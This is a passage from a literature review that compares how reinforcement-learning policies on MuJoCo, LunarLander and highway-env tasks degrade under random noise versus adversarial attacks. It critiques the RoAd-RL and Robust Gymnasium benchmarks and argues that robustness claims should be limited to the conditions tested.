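| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Distribution not given | Critic-based, MAD, Robust Sarsa; PGD on Atari | Observations | Six MuJoCo tasks, Atari games | PPO, DDPG, DQN | Same maximum (MuJoCo) |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Uniform | Critic-based, MAD, Robust Sarsa, Snooping, learned adversary | Observations | Four MuJoCo robots | PPO | Same maximum |
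| Liu and colleagues (2024) | Several kinds | FGSM, PGD, action gradient | Observations, actions | Five MuJoCo robots | PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC | No |
| Ayabe and colleagues (2024) | Uniform, fixed for the episode | Differential evolution | Actions | Three MuJoCo robots | PPO, SAC, TD3, three offline methods | Same maximum |
| Nie and colleagues (2025) | Uniform, or ε with a random sign | Several, including a specially trained critic | Actions | MuJoCo robots, two Box2D tasks | PPO, TD3 | Same maximum |
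| Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) | Uniform | MAD, Robust Sarsa, critic-based, learned adversaries | Observations | Four MuJoCo robots | PPO, SAC | Same maximum |
| Gu and colleagues (2025) | Gaussian | None | Observations, actions | HalfCheetah | PPO, SAC | – |
| Gu and colleagues (2025) | Uniform, from 0.2 to 0.8 | Language model | Observations | Ant | PPO | Same range |
| Glossop (2022) | White noise | None | Observations, forces | Cart and pole | PPO, SAC, others | – |
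| Rodić (2025) | Gaussian | None | Observations | CartPole, highway-env | Four versions of PPO | – |
| Satheesh and colleagues (2025) | Gaussian; random replacement of actions | None | Observations, actions, physics | Four MuJoCo robots | PPO, DDPG, SAC | – |
| Huang and colleagues (2017) | None | FGSM | Observations | Atari games | DQN, TRPO, A3C | – |
| Andam and colleagues (2026) | None | Robust Sarsa, learned adversaries | Observations | MuJoCo robots | Six robust methods | – |
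| *RoAd-RL* (2026) | None | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | Observations | LunarLander, highway-env | DQN, PPO, SAC | – |

Seven of the fifteen studies included both random and adversarial tests in more than one environment, and five of those seven appeared before 2025, so the comparison Rodić found missing already existed in several studies. The list can't show what studies "usually" do, because it is weighted towards papers that compare noise with attacks.

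None of the seven studies appears to have used Gaussian noise. The table sorts them by the noise and the strongest attack each one used. The last column contains attacks that researchers fitted to each policy using the rewards it earned, such as Robust Sarsa and learned adversaries. These attacks generally did the most damage in earlier comparisons.

| | No attack | Simpler attack | Attack fitted to the policy's rewards |
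|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Rodić; Satheesh; Gu | – | – |
| Other random perturbation | Glossop | Kos and Song; Mandlekar; Liu; Gu | Zhang (2020 and 2021); Ayabe; Nie; Nakanishi |
| No random perturbation | – | Huang; *RoAd-RL* | Andam |

None of these studies tests both Gaussian noise and an attack on the same policy, let alone a strong attack of matched size across several environments and algorithms, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Comparing the Gaussian results with the attack results therefore means comparing different policies and often different observation scales, which can make noise on HalfCheetah look almost as harmful as an attack.

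Filling the gap would take little extra compute, because the attacks account for most of the computation. Researchers who had already attacked PPO and SAC on four robots could add three levels of Gaussian noise, with 50 episodes per level for each policy. That would take 1,200 episodes, or at most 1.2 million steps, fewer than the 2 million that Nie and colleagues typically used to train one policy. Setting σ to 0.58ε for one level and to ε for another would also show how much it matters whether σ is chosen to match noise types or to match the attack's size.

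Another gap is that studies combining strong attacks with random noise run those attacks almost entirely on simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also tested DQN on Atari games, but with PGD, an attack that isn't fitted to the policy's rewards. None of the studies that combine strong attacks with random noise uses CartPole or highway-env, the two environments in Rodić's thesis. Only Liu and colleagues tested both random perturbations and attacks on both observations and actions, but they did not match their sizes.

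Nie and colleagues partly fill one gap from the previous section, where tests of noise-trained policies used only weak attacks. They trained a version of PPO with random noise on its actions, then ran their strongest action attack on it. Under attack, it scored higher than ordinary PPO on Hopper (1,773 against 1,473) but lower on Walker2d (899 against 1,319). When the test used noise with a random sign instead, the noise-trained Walker2d policy scored slightly higher than ordinary PPO (4,179 against 3,992), so the training would have appeared to work if judged by a noise test alone.

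### The same attacks in two environments

*RoAd-RL*, a software library and benchmark from June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on the environment. Its developers trained DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander and on highway-v0, the basic driving task in highway-env. They tested the six policies under four attack conditions (three gradient-based attacks and no attack), each with eight defence options (including none), for a total of 192 configurations. They ran 120 episodes of each configuration at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, or 115,200 episodes in total.

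The software allows random noise as an attack, but the published grid doesn't include it. Gaussian noise appears only as a defence, so the benchmark compares attacks only with one another.

The scores below are for policies without a defence, and 1 again means no loss.

| Algorithm | Attack | LunarLander | highway-v0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.969 |
| DQN | PGD | 0.848 | 0.989 |
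| DQN | JSMA | 0.920 | 1.001 |
| PPO | FGSM | 1.282 | 1.000 |
| PPO | PGD | 1.428 | 1.000 |
| PPO | JSMA | 1.471 | 1.000 |
| SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 1.002 |
| SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 1.004 |
| SAC | JSMA | 0.802 | 1.003 |

Under PGD, SAC scored 0.590 on LunarLander, the lowest score in the table, and 1.004 on the highway, where the attack did not reduce its score. Researchers who tested only one of these environments would conclude that SAC is either dangerously sensitive to PGD or immune to it, depending on which one they chose.

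Part of this contrast may come from the attack budget. The benchmark measures ε in the l∞ norm for policies with discrete actions, such as DQN, but in the l2 norm for those with continuous actions, such as SAC. An l2 budget of 0.05, spread evenly, moves each of LunarLander's eight readings by 0.018 and each of the highway's 25 readings by only 0.010. The attack on DQN could move every reading by the full 0.05 in both environments. Because the attack on SAC had a smaller budget, SAC's poor score on LunarLander is more striking and its perfect score on the highway is less impressive.

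The highway policies also seem to have been trained in different versions of the environment. SAC's best average return in training was 163.5, while DQN's was 19.1 and PPO's 28.1. With highway-env's default settings, an episode lasts 40 seconds and gives at most 1 point per second, so no policy could score above 40. The SAC version must have had longer episodes, more decisions per second or a different reward scale.

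Each algorithm also has only one trained policy per environment. The three random seeds change the test episodes but not the training, so the table can't show whether a second SAC policy would be equally vulnerable.

FGSM harms DQN more than PGD does, which is unexpected because PGD is supposed to be the stronger version of FGSM. The developers suggest that a single gradient step is enough to cross the policy's decision boundaries. Another possible reason is that PGD's ten small steps can partly cancel each other out, whereas FGSM always moves a reading by the full ε.

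### Scores of more than 1, and of exactly 1

PPO on LunarLander scored between 1.28 and 1.47, which would suggest that the attacks helped it. The developers warn against reading this as robustness, because the policy was weak before any attack. Its best average in training was 122.5, less than half the averages of DQN (273.4) and SAC (286.0). An attack pushes a policy away from its preferred action, and if that action is often bad, the replacement may well be better.

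Dividing by the clean return then magnifies the gain. With the defence that clips unusual readings, PPO's score fell to −16.6. If the clean return had been 122.5, this would mean an average of about −2,000 points per episode, which seems implausible when the penalty for a crash is 100 points. The policy's clean return in the test was probably much lower. If it was about 20, a score of 1.47 is a gain of 9 points in a game where the other two policies earned over 270.

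PPO's highway scores in the benchmark are also odd because all 21, one for each combination of three attacks and seven defence options, are exactly 1.000. This includes the scores with "feature squeezing", a defence that rounds each reading to one of 16 levels and lowers DQN's highway score by up to 9%. It also includes the scores with two defences that cut SAC's score to between 0.15 and 0.32. If PPO's actions depended on its observations, at least some of these distortions should have changed its return.

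This policy most likely ignores its input and always does the same thing, such as braking. The developers do not discuss this, so it is an inference, but the returns are consistent with it. With highway-env's default rewards, a car that never crashes and always drives at the lowest target speed earns 0.67 points per second, or up to 0.73 if it keeps to the right. That comes to between 27 and 29 points over 40 seconds, and PPO's best training average was 28.1. A fault in the test software could also produce identical scores, but the same software did change PPO's results on LunarLander.

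A constant policy, such as a CartPole policy that always pushes left, is perfectly robust to perturbed observations only because it ignores them. Researchers can detect such a policy by feeding it observations recorded in a different episode. If the return stays the same, the policy's robustness score is uninformative.

SAC's highway policy clearly uses its observations, because its score fell from 1.004 to 0.530 under a defence that replaces each observation with the average of the last three. Averaging should smooth out brief errors, and on LunarLander it raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. It presumably lowered the highway score because averaged positions lag behind moving traffic. A study limited to one environment and the three attacks would have missed both this reversal and the highway policy's weakness to a mild delay, since none of the attacks hurt that policy.

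### What Robust Gymnasium offers and what it measured

*Robust Gymnasium*, the 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, has the widest range of options. Its tasks range from simple games to robot hands and teams of robots, although not every task supports every disturbance. The user chooses what to disturb (observations, rewards, actions or the environment), how often, and in which of four ways:

- random noise, either Gaussian or uniform;
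- adversarial disturbances, from any algorithm the user supplies;
- changes to the robot itself, such as a longer torso;
- changes to its surroundings, such as wind.

The published experiments cover only a small part of this range. For ordinary PPO and SAC, Gu and colleagues mainly tested Gaussian noise on HalfCheetah. They also added Gaussian noise to a two-agent version of HalfCheetah and to Walker2d with safety limits, but in those experiments the noise was present during training. The algorithms designed for robustness were tested only under changes to the environment, such as varying gravity or a door in a different position, not with noise or attacks on their observations.

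Even the HalfCheetah results show why testing one noise level is not enough to tell how fast the damage grows. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, action noise did less harm than observation noise at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, but its damage grew more between the two levels. PPO lost a further 718 points to action noise over that increase, and a further 285 to observation noise.

One graph has the misleading title "post-training attack on reward". It shows policies that were trained with noisy rewards and tested without perturbation. These policies did better than the one trained on exact rewards. That result may be useful when training a policy, but it does not measure how a fixed policy degrades.

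Gu and colleagues tested only one attack, in which a large language model alters the robot's state. The prompt describes the current state and the last two rewards, and includes instructions to change the state slightly if the reward has risen, with noise between 0.2 and 0.8. They ran this attack against PPO on Ant and compared it with uniform noise from the same range. The attack reduced the reward more than the uniform noise did, and it did more harm when applied every 100 steps than every 500.

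This comparison has several weaknesses. Noise between 0.2 and 0.8 averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so it is mostly a constant error rather than random fluctuation. The sample code passes the language model's answer to the policy without checking that it stayed within the range. The language model receives no information about the policy's parameters, and the paper does not indicate how close its attack comes to the worst case.

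Random and adversarial results appear side by side for only one algorithm on one robot, with uniform noise, and are shown only in a graph. The Gaussian results can't be compared directly with the adversarial ones because they come from a different robot and a different noise size. The software lets a user test a learned adversary and Gaussian noise on the same task, but Gu and colleagues did not run that comparison.

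They also recommend moving from random noise, which they class as easy, to adversarial disturbances, which they class as hard. Adversarial disturbances are harder only if the attack is effective, and the critic-based attack on PPO was sometimes no more harmful than uniform noise.

### When a narrow study is enough

One possible defense of narrow studies is that they isolate causes. If an experiment changes the noise, the environment and the algorithm at once, nobody can tell which made the difference, so it is standard good practice to vary one factor at a time.

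A narrow study is enough to support a claim about what can happen. Zhang and colleagues used one gridworld, one policy and one attack to prove that a policy can be fragile without containing a neural network. Similarly, a single Pong policy is enough to show that the timing of an attack can matter.

A careful experiment in a single environment is less reliable for claims about how much harm a perturbation does, or which algorithm resists it best, because the effects often differ between environments. Uniform noise ruined SAC on Ant but not on Hopper, and smoothing helped SAC on LunarLander but hurt it in the highway environment. In each case, a correct result from one environment would be wrong for the other.

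Even a narrow experiment can fail to isolate a cause. Rodić compares plain PPO with Recurrent PPO to find the effect of memory, but their training schedules also differed. Plain PPO collected 2,048 steps between updates and went over each batch four times, while Recurrent PPO collected 512 steps and went over each batch ten times. Any of these differences could have contributed to the recurrent policy's low clean return on CartPole. To isolate memory, Rodić would have needed to give both versions the same training schedule, or tune each one separately until it had learned the task.

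Broad studies leave researchers less time to check each result. *RoAd-RL* used default training settings for all 192 configurations, and two of its six policies were probably not worth testing. Few groups could run an attack search as thorough as that of Andam and colleagues for every algorithm and environment in a large grid, so wider coverage will usually mean weaker attacks and less reliable estimates of the worst case.

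A reasonable compromise is to limit the claim to what the experiment covered. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that claims of robustness specify which parts of the system were disturbed and which changes were tested, because a system that withstands one change in a sensor may not withstand another. By that standard, Rodić's thesis supports a claim about Gaussian observation noise in four versions of PPO on two tasks, but not its broader claim that noise training or memory improves robustness to "real-world uncertainties".
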